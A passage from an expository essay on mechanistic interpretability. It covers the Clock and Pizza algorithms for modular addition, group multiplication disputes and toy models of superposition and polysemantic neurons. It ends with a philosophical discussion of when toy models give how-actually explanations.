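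Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the algorithm the networks learned changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, this change happened closer to ordinary attention, and after several tries the researchers got a very wide network with fully ordinary attention to learn Pizza. They suspect that some networks use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

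Many networks fitted neither description, though all of them could add. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular representations. Some of the others represented the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

A single Pizza network shows that a transformer can do modular addition well without using the Clock. Like a run of Schelling's checkerboard, it is a counterexample to a claim of necessity, one that was easy to believe before the Pizza was discovered. It also makes finding a circle in a network weaker evidence for the Clock, because the two algorithms start from identical circles.

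### A closer look inside the Pizza

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how the feed-forward layer of a Pizza network doubles the angle. According to their paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes*, earlier researchers had shown that the layer does this, but only by running every input through it and looking at the outputs.

Each neuron, they found, has a preferred direction on the circle, which they write as an angle φ. It responds when the midpoint lies roughly in that direction, and its contribution to the score of c follows a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The preferred directions spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each neuron, and the exact area is known:

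∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The angle doubles because the outgoing shift is twice the incoming one. In the main network, the sum over the actual neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

But when they fitted the two formulas to the complete scores of this supposed Pizza network, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula for 86%. The order reversed only when they isolated the part of the computation that works by absolute values, where the Clock formula accounted for 85% and the Pizza formula for 99%.

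The difference came from a weak second wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), which favours the correct answer most strongly when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak. The network uses the Pizza's mechanism, but the added term makes its output look like a Clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed extra circles that compensate in this way and derived a term of the same form. They gave these "accompanying pizzas" little importance because their network remained 99.7% accurate without them. Both observations can be right, since a term may change the scores substantially while rarely changing which answer scores highest. Zhong and colleagues also trained with weight decay 200 times as strong, and they conjectured that weight decay prunes the extra circles.

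Yip and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input had the same main frequency as its output. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of the shift held closely at every frequency.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza both implement the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Similarly, most people would say that a search procedure is still one algorithm when a programmer writes it with different data structures.

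The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

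This works because 91 is 7 × 13, whereas a prime like 113 has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use "approximate cosets" instead. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of numbers that lie close together when we rearrange the circle to suit that frequency. Each frequency narrows down the answer to such a group, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all the groups. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use exact cosets when the modulus has factors. Networks were somewhat more likely to use them, but often alongside other frequencies, and the neurons behaved alike in both cases.

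Their account also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. They proved a bound on how many randomly chosen frequencies a network needs for the correct answer to score clearly above the others, and this bound grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, it implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by at least 0.4, out of a maximum score of 4. For a modulus of a million, the bound is twelve frequencies. They then counted the frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli and found that the number grew roughly logarithmically.

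One exception is networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, which use every available frequency. Adding a second layer or a learned representation reduces this to a few frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

I​n *On the geometry and topology of representations* the proposed unity is geometric.

This 2025 paper hypothesizes that a pair of inputs corresponds to a point on a torus (the surface of a ring), with one circle for each input, and that all these networks compute the same map from the torus to the circle of answers through different intermediate steps. But that map is modular addition written in coordinates. Any network that places its numbers on circles and adds correctly must compute something equivalent, so the interesting differences are still in the intermediate steps.

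Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on what we want to explain. The description they share is better for explaining why networks use few frequencies, since it covers both. But it doesn't explain why one network has trouble with nearly opposite inputs and another doesn't. For that, we need to know which network averages and which multiplies.

### The dispute over group multiplication

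A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and this one S5. The numbers modulo p also form a group under addition, but in S5 the order of the two steps matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock to groups of all kinds. Each element of a group can be represented by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. Chughtai et al. claimed that networks consistently learn to combine group elements through such matrices, although which matrices a network learns varies from run to run.

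In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined networks for S5 and S6 and concluded instead that the networks use cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all rearrangements that send the first object to the third place. A network can work out where an object ends up from where the first rearrangement sends it and where the second sends whatever is in that place. Enough facts of this kind determine the whole result. Stander and colleagues urged researchers to treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

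*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) provides one such test, which uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation captures most of what the network does, the guarantee should be high. On 100 networks for S5, the coset explanation never produced a useful guarantee. An alternative explanation, which combines matrices with particular sets of vectors, produced good guarantees for some networks. Closer inspection of many of the others showed specific ways they departed from it.

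The failed guarantee shows that the coset explanation, as tested, left out much of what determines the scores, but it doesn't prove that cosets play no part. The idealised coset network did score the right answers above the wrong ones, but the real networks differed from it too much for the guarantee to hold for them. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless take Stander and colleagues to have refuted the matrix account, and conjecture that networks for every group use exact or approximate cosets. They acknowledge that they haven't examined the groups between the two extremes of modular addition and rearrangements, and I would treat the conjecture as open.

 

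### What these results make it reasonable to claim

We can make how-actually claims about the trained networks themselves. Nanda and colleagues' main network gives correct sums because it combines rotations at five frequencies, and the interventions directly support this causal claim. There is also good evidence that Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network works by averaging. The evidence is weaker for the many networks that nobody has examined so closely, and most networks without circles still have no worked-out explanation.

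Even these claims have needed correction, although the researchers could inspect all the weights and try all the inputs. They revised the formula for the Pizza's scores, disagreed about cosets and kept finding unexplained parts. The general finding that networks represent the numbers as waves at certain frequencies has lasted, but the more specific claims about how networks combine those waves have held up less well. A how-actually explanation may be true and still leave out something that matters for the next question.

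The same experiments establish objective possibilities about gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the loss. In the notation of the previous section, they show that ◇(a network gives correct sums because it combines rotations), where the diamond means that training can produce such a network. They show the same for averaging. One network of each kind is enough to establish these claims, and no later discovery about language models could overturn them.

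Further work has examined other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small number of frequencies in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another and have no attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that added numbers presented as pictures and also used periodic features and trigonometric identities.

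Theorists have begun to explain why training produces these solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks and proposes that frequencies compete in something like a lottery, in which the random starting weights favour some over others. This would explain why otherwise identical networks use different frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the mathematical treatment from modular addition to groups in general. Such results can support more than a how-possibly explanation because they aim to show what training will produce under stated conditions, but they apply only where those conditions hold.

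The results so far suggest only a hypothesis about how language models add, partly because ordinary sums don't wrap around at 113. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which extends the task to sums of up to five numbers, acknowledges that it is still hard to fully understand how transformers and large language models perform even modular addition. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks, and that analyzing a single circuit took them a great deal of manual work.

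If researchers find that a language model represents numbers as waves, they will still have to find out whether it multiplies the waves, averages them or does something else.

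## What toy models of superposition show to be possible

Superposition is a proposal about how networks store information, whatever their task. It grew out of a puzzle about neurons. Researchers would like each neuron to respond to one kind of thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron was highly active for pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic.

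*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the puzzle of why single neurons respond to unrelated features to a 2016 paper. One proposed answer was superposition, which would force features to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, and they set out to provide one.

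### Squeezing a long list through a short one

They trained networks to copy a list of n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Each number stands for one feature. It is 0 if the feature is absent and otherwise gives its strength, up to 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of features, h is the compressed list and x′ is the reconstruction. As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has its own column of W, written Wᵢ, which is its direction in the compressed space, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back.

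How much feature j leaks into the output for feature i depends on the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. The dot product of Wᵢ with itself is its squared length, and this determines how strongly feature i comes back. The bias, b, adds a constant to each output. Training reduces the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. In the data, the features are independent of each other. Each is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

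Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the network's error. Suppose there are five equally important features, two dimensions and no bias, and we test the network on the five inputs that have a single feature at 1. If the network gives two features a dimension each and drops the other three, its squared errors add up to 3. If it spreads all five directions evenly round a circle, the best total it can reach is also 3, because interference between features adds as much error as storing the other three removes.

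### Five features in two dimensions

With the ReLU and a bias, the circle reproduces all five inputs perfectly when the directions are 72 degrees apart, so that their tips form a regular pentagon. Each direction has a squared length of 1.447, and each output has a bias of −0.447.

If feature 1 has value 1 and the others are 0, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, each receive 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, which the bias cancels. Features 3 and 4 are 144 degrees away and receive −1.171, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero.

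Mistakes appear when features coincide.

| Active at 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 3 point in largely opposite directions, so they mostly cancel, and what remains points towards feature 2. The output therefore includes feature 2, which is absent from the input, and neither of the features that are present. When all five are active they cancel completely, and the output is the same as for an empty input.

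How much these mistakes matter depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, two or more are active together in about 0.1% of all inputs and about 2% of inputs with any active features. If each is active 50% of the time, two or more are active together in about 81% of inputs, and the pentagon is a poor choice.

Even when only one feature is active, the pentagon recovers it exactly only at full strength. It returns a feature at 0.5 as 0.276, and any feature below about 0.31 as zero. Elhage and colleagues used inputs with values anywhere between 0 and 1, so their trained pentagons were a compromise, with a slight negative bias and the lengths of the directions adjusted to compensate.

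### Abrupt changes and regular shapes

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

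Opposite pairs work because when only one feature is active, it makes the other's output negative, and the ReLU sets that output to zero. Errors arise only when both features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, quantifies how much the ReLU contributes. For two features in one dimension, the share of their variation that a ReLU readout misses shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer, while every linear readout misses at least half.

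In this smallest case, the network can drop one feature, drop the other or store them as an opposite pair. Elhage and colleagues varied feature sparsity and the second feature's relative importance, and compared the trained networks with exact formulas for the loss of each arrangement. At certain settings, the loss of one arrangement falls below that of another, so the best arrangement changes abruptly.

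Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the same case exactly (without the bias) and found that some of the changes are gradual rather than sudden jumps. He also found another arrangement, which occurs when the features are dense and both are important. Both features then have a weight of about 0.71 and so point the same way, and the network stores a blend from which the two can't be separated. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022), which Sachan later co-wrote, studies why neurons mix features.

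With many features, the results were strangely orderly. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, a member of an opposite pair gets 1/2, and a corner of a pentagon gets 2/5. The fractions clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a regular shape. The other shapes were triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and square antiprisms, which fit eight features into three dimensions (3/8). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves.

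Elhage and colleagues thought some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a quirk of the toy model. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the regular shapes depend on the features being equally important, equally sparse and independent. If one feature becomes rarer in a pentagon whose features are each active 5% of the time, the others move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution drops it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room and side by side if there isn't, and they merge into one when space is very short.

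### Neurons and computation

The compressed layer in this model has no neurons in any useful sense. Rotating all the directions together would leave the output unchanged, so there is no point in asking what a particular coordinate responds to. The coordinates can be treated as neurons if the network applies a ReLU to each one separately. Elhage and colleagues tried this with the copying task, but the task doesn't need a second ReLU, and training tended to produce networks that avoided its effect.

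*Toy Models of Superposition* also describes networks trained to output the absolute value of every feature, a task that needs a nonlinear hidden layer. The features ranged from −1 to 1. Two neurons can handle one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this method. Forty neurons could handle twenty features in the same way, but the researchers gave them a hundred features of steadily declining importance. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were always active, and still did when they were active 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly so. In between, the same layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

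Some of the shared neurons had lopsided weights. For example, a neuron may have input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a spurious 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference is therefore in the second output. Another neuron strongly suppresses that output whenever the first feature would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

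The evidence for computation in superposition is weaker than the evidence for storage. Elhage and colleagues couldn't easily measure how much extra computation superposition made possible, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so the losses aren't comparable. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the features it outputs. A layer could meet that definition while computing most of those features badly.

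A later debate concerned a network with 50 neurons that has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes that the network does this by sharing neurons. According to the summary in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the objection is that the network, when trained on squared errors, largely relies on a term that mixes the features together.

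*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a different outcome when the loss uses the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. With a fourth power, one large error adds much more to the loss than several small ones, so neglecting half of the features is penalized more heavily. In the resulting network, each feature activates its own small set of neurons, and the output weights decode the pattern. The paper also states that until very recently all toy models of computation in superposition were designed by hand rather than trained, which implies that the absolute-value network doesn't count as a trained example. The "likely" in the title is appropriate because people who study these small networks still disagree about them.

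There is also a theoretical reason to distinguish storage from computation. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute every task in the family than a layer needs just to store the answers.

### What had seemed impossible

A layer with m dimensions can hold more than m features, although people used to linear models would have expected m to be the limit. Two mathematical ideas that were already known help explain how. First, a high-dimensional space can contain an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Second, compressed sensing can recover a long list from a small number of measurements, provided that most entries are zero.

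Compressed sensing, however, solves an optimisation problem to recover each list, while the toy network has only one set of weights, a bias and a ReLU. "Toy Models of Superposition" showed that these are enough, and that ordinary training finds the solution. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results.

Before the toy models, no one had seen an explanation at work for why neurons respond to unrelated things. The models support the claim that it is possible that neurons do this because features are in superposition. The absolute-value network matters most here because its individual neurons are meaningful. The researchers kept forty neurons and a hundred features and changed only how often the features were active, and the neurons went from responding to one feature each to responding to several. This comes close to a how-actually explanation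 for that network.

The claim is objective and quite general, but extending it to a language model requires assuming, among other things, that the model's features are sparse and independent. Sparsity is plausible, since most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, to use Elhage and colleagues' example, but independence is much less plausible, because a text that mentions him is more likely to mention civil rights.

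The toy models also differ from language models in their training objective. The copying loss rewards a network for returning every feature separately, and even the absolute-value task has a separate target for each feature. A language model learns to predict the next token, so it only has to keep distinctions that help with that. If two features always imply the same prediction, the model could blend them and predict just as well.

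The most troublesome assumption is that the list of features is given. In the toy model, the features are the inputs, so we can count them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the number of features depends on how we define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions, but mostly defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes "more features than neurons" partly a claim about other, larger networks that may not exist.

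### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

Rotation is a simple alternative to superposition as an explanation of why a neuron responds to several features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives the example of a layer with three dimensions and three features, "noun", "singular" and "animal". Each feature could lie along the axis of a single neuron. The features could instead have the directions (1, 2, 2)/3, (2, 1, −2)/3 and (2, −2, 1)/3. Every neuron would then respond to all three features, but a linear readout would still recover each one perfectly because the directions are at right angles.

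The rotation account shows that we can't infer superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. Shi and colleagues therefore leave neurons out of their definition of superposition and define it by whether the features' directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover the features. Rotation is most plausible in layers where the coordinates have no special role. A ReLU makes it more likely, but not certain, that features will line up with neurons.

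Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random initial weights make one neuron slightly more responsive to a given feature than the others are, and training increases this difference. If a penalty on the weights also favours using few neurons, that neuron ends up as the only one representing the feature. Sometimes the same neuron happens to start out the most responsive to two features, and it then ends up representing both.

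With n features and m neurons, such accidents should produce roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of sharing a leading neuron. In about half of the cases where two features share one, the neuron's weights for them have opposite signs, so the ReLU at the output can separate the two features and training leaves the arrangement in place. For 256 features, the estimate is 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. The experiments fitted the estimate fairly well.

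In these experiments two features never occurred together, so sharing a neuron caused no errors. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors and training would favor separating them, so the estimate may be too high for realistic data. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents the mechanism as an addition to superposition, not a replacement, and a single network could well contain both. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions another candidate mechanism, in which random disruption during training favors redundant storage of features.

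Correlated features suggest a rival to superposition as an explanation of why a neuron responds to several features. Elhage and colleagues found that if two features usually occur together and their toy model has room for only one direction, it stores the sum of the features and discards the difference. A neuron along that direction responds to both features because it represents their combination. McGrath's blend goes further by mixing two independent features. The resulting neuron would respond to unrelated things, but no decoder could separate them afterwards, so the blend isn't superposition in Shi and colleagues' sense.

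Networks might also store features in ways that aren't directions at all. Elhage and colleagues give a scheme for packing two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal digit roughly records x, and the remaining digits record y. A neuron with activation t would respond to both. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks often do this, because the scheme looks hard to learn and a network would have to unpack the numbers before it could compute with them in the usual way. Their reasons are sensible, but they called their view an intuition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes a less extreme departure from representing each feature as a single direction. Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry, although the usual methods can still find local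 structure in them.

Finally, some neurons that look polysemantic may respond to only one thing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may share a word form. A neuron that is active for river banks and for savings banks could be responding to the word "bank". The number of neurons counted as polysemantic also depends on the definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, an early language model, it finds more than 60% overlap between the two classes of the IMDB dataset, favourable and unfavourable film reviews. These reviews have a great deal in common, so the overlap is weak evidence that neurons respond to unrelated things.

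### What Elhage and colleagues said about real networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls it fair to say that networks show these properties in some regimes, but "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". It also offers the hypothesis that the networks we use are noisily simulating larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

Elhage and colleagues argued that the toy models are relevant mainly because their predictions fit what researchers had already observed. Real networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature, but most of the rival mechanisms predict this too. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which is better evidence for distinguishing between the mechanisms. The toy model predicts more sharing among rarer features, and later layers plausibly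 detect rarer things. Accidental collisions give no obvious reason to expect the rise. The argument depends on the later features actually being rarer, which Elhage and colleagues offered only as a natural explanation.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. It suggests that this layer might distinguish between readings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and that features for these readings would be very sparse. The shared spelling could mislead here, since a neuron that is active for "die" in both languages may not yet distinguish the two words.

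Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and how they form during training. This seems right, because the shapes depend far more on the artificial data than superposition does.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Work since 2025 has tested how much the results depend on the original setup. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) lets some features occur more often than others and finds that weight decay controls the degree of superposition. Whether features overlap therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes three outcomes, depending on the data and the width of the layer: the network stores no more features than it has dimensions, stores more but drops some, or stores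 them all.

The assumption that features are independent most needed relaxing. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) replaces the random lists with lists drawn from real text. Each common word is a feature, with the value 1 if the word appears in a passage and 0 if it doesn't, so the features are correlated the way words are.

Correlations can also determine which features share space. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between features in ten networks with different random starts. With six features in two dimensions, the average similarity between networks was 0.18 if the features were uncorrelated, but 0.92 if correlations linked all of them. With ninety features in thirty dimensions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.80. If real data are correlated in this way, separately trained networks should tend to mix the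 same features. Accidental collisions should vary with the starting weights, so comparing networks might help to tell the two mechanisms apart.

Other work studies interference in weights rather than activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that this interference is a central obstacle to moving from an explanation of a model's behaviour on one example to a general account of its circuits.

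All these toy models rely on a known list of features. In a language model, researchers have to infer the features from the activations before they can test whether the features overlap, and a mistake in inferring them could look like superposition.

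## When a toy model explains what actually happens

A model of the Earth's orbit that includes only the Sun and the Earth leaves out almost everything, as does Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Yet the orbit model explains why the Earth actually moves as it does, while the checkerboard explains only how a city could become segregated. Reutlinger and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the orbit model is based on Newtonian mechanics, whereas the checkerboard isn't based on any comparable theory. They don't discuss neural networks, but we can ask whether a small network is based on such a theory.

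### False assumptions in a true explanation

On their account, a toy model is extremely simple because it includes only a few of the factors responsible for a phenomenon. It is also strongly idealised, meaning that it omits or deliberately distorts things that affect the real system, for instance by making every agent perfectly rational. Finally, it must be a model of a phenomenon, not just of a set of data. Simplicity and idealisation come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between toy models and other models.

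A toy model may give a how-actually explanation even though its idealised assumptions are literally false. Most philosophers accept what Reutlinger and colleagues call the veridicality condition, which requires an explanans to be true or approximately true. Idealised assumptions seem to violate this condition, but they may satisfy it if we can read them as harmless simplifications or as indirect statements of something true. Anyone who reads them this way has to justify doing so.

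The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. Reutlinger and colleagues adapt this into their "refined simple view". On this view, a scientist who grasps a model has how-actually understanding of a phenomenon if the model provides a how-actually explanation of it, and how-possibly understanding if the model provides a how-possibly explanation. They leave it to cognitive science to find out what grasping is, though one way to grasp a model is to be able to picture how the system will behave.

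A model can be too realistic to grasp. The sociologist Peter Hedström modelled youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, and used demographic data to set their ages, marital status and past unemployment. Reutlinger and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can grasp this model, so on their view it doesn't provide understanding. Language models have the same problem on a far larger scale.

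### The Sun and one planet

A toy model is embedded if it is also a model of a well-confirmed general theory. The Sun-plus-one-planet model contains only two bodies and the gravity between them. Newton's laws hold in it, and they imply that the planet's orbit is approximately an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

We can also use Newton's laws to estimate how much leaving out the other planets matters. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and never comes much closer to the Earth than four times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Since gravity weakens with the square of the distance, Jupiter's pull on the Earth is at most about 1/16,000 of the Sun's. Anyone who needs a more accurate orbit can use the same laws to include Jupiter.

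This way of defending idealisations, by showing how to remove them, comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin. The false assumptions only keep the calculation manageable, and the model remains approximately true of the real orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that an embedded toy model explains how-actually if its theory justifies the idealisations in a way that is compatible with the veridicality condition, and not merely because it belongs to a good theory.

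### Three defences that fail for some models

An autonomous toy model has no well-confirmed general theory behind it. Examples include the checkerboard and a model of incomes by the physicists Drăgulescu and Yakovenko. In their model, two agents chosen at random pool all their money and divide it at random. After many such exchanges, the incomes roughly follow the distribution found in many real economies. The mathematics comes from the well-confirmed physics of colliding gas molecules, but nobody has confirmed that this physics applies to economic exchange, so the model is still autonomous.

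McMullin's defence fails for such models because it needs a theory to guide the corrections. People can still make the models more realistic by trial and error. A later version of the income model lets agents save part of their money, and it fits the data better. But nobody used a general law to choose that change or predict its effect.

Strevens offers a second defence, minimalism, which treats an idealisation as a true statement that the omitted factor makes no difference. This works well for the ideal gas law. To apply it to the checkerboard, we would have to claim that income and education make no difference to segregation, which we can't simply assume.

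According to a third defence, dispositionalism, the model truly describes how a system tends to behave when nothing interferes. Many things interfere in Chicago, so we would need laws for how the tendencies combine. Quantum mechanics has such laws for some of its toy models, but none exist for cities.

Reutlinger and colleagues claim only that these defences fail for some autonomous toy models, and they don't rule out better defences. A referee suggested that a minimalist could appeal to how well Schelling's result holds up when the rules change.

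A model that fails all three tests can still provide how-possibly understanding, which they think has three functions. The modal function is to show what is possible or necessary. For example, the Pizza network showed that a network can add without multiplying in its attention layer. The heuristic function is to help people build better models, and researchers can use the Clock to work out what to look for in a language model. Toy models also have a pedagogical function, since students can calculate with them.

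### A model or a specimen

Reutlinger and colleagues restrict their account to mathematical models. They set aside material models, such as Watson and Crick's metal model of DNA and the simple organisms that biologists study in place of more complicated ones. A trained network could belong in either group. We can write it as a mathematical function, but it is also a product of training that people experiment on.

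If we treat a small network as a mathematical model of a language model, the toy model of superposition has all three marks of a toy model, since Elhage and colleagues built it to account for neurons in real networks. The modular-addition network is a less obvious case. It is simple and strongly idealised, but it models arithmetic in language models only when somebody uses it that way. On this reading, the idealisations need a defence, and the table lists what each defence would require.

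| Defence | Modular addition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the idealisations | A theory of what happens to the rotations when training covers ordinary text instead of one table of sums | A theory of which features overlap when they are correlated and nobody has listed them |
| Minimalism | Evidence that depth, other tasks and the form of attention don't affect the method | Evidence that correlations and the copying objective don't affect the overlap |
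| Dispositionalism | A law for combining a tendency to learn rotations with a tendency to memorise common sums | A law for combining a tendency to share directions with pressure to keep some features apart |

Experiments have already shown that several of these differences matter, which is a problem for minimalism. Changing the form of attention switched networks between the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and correlations between features changed how they shared space.

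We can instead study the small network in its own right, as geneticists study fruit flies. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suits this reading because it defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of falsifiable, causal-mechanistic explanations of neural networks, so the network is what researchers explain. This approach makes no false assumptions about language models, so there are no idealisations to defend. But applying the findings to a language model requires evidence that it and the small network are alike in the respects that matter. Biologists can often appeal to common descent for such evidence, while interpretability researchers have to rely on shared components and similar training.

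On the second reading, the toy model is the formula, a weighted sum of cosines that gives a simple, idealised description of the scores that Nanda and colleagues' network computes. The formula is not based on a general theory, but minimalism still works because their interventions indicated that what it leaves out was not helping the network to add. The formula is therefore an autonomous toy model that explains what actually happens in that network. This is compatible with Reutlinger and colleagues' claim, which is only about some autonomous models.

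On either reading, we need further argument to extend the explanation from the small network to the large one. A theory of trained networks could help in both cases, by justifying the idealisations or showing which similarities matter.

### Known equations and missing answers

In one sense such a theory already exists. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that we know the architecture, the data, the objective and the weight-update rule, and can record every weight at every step of training. Small and large networks both follow known update rules, so someone might conclude that a small network is embedded in the theory of gradient descent just as the two-body orbit is embedded in Newtonian mechanics.

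An embedding theory for networks must let us predict how a result changes when we change the size of the network, the data or the objective. With the update rule alone, we can find out only by training the larger network and examining it, which is the task we hoped to avoid.

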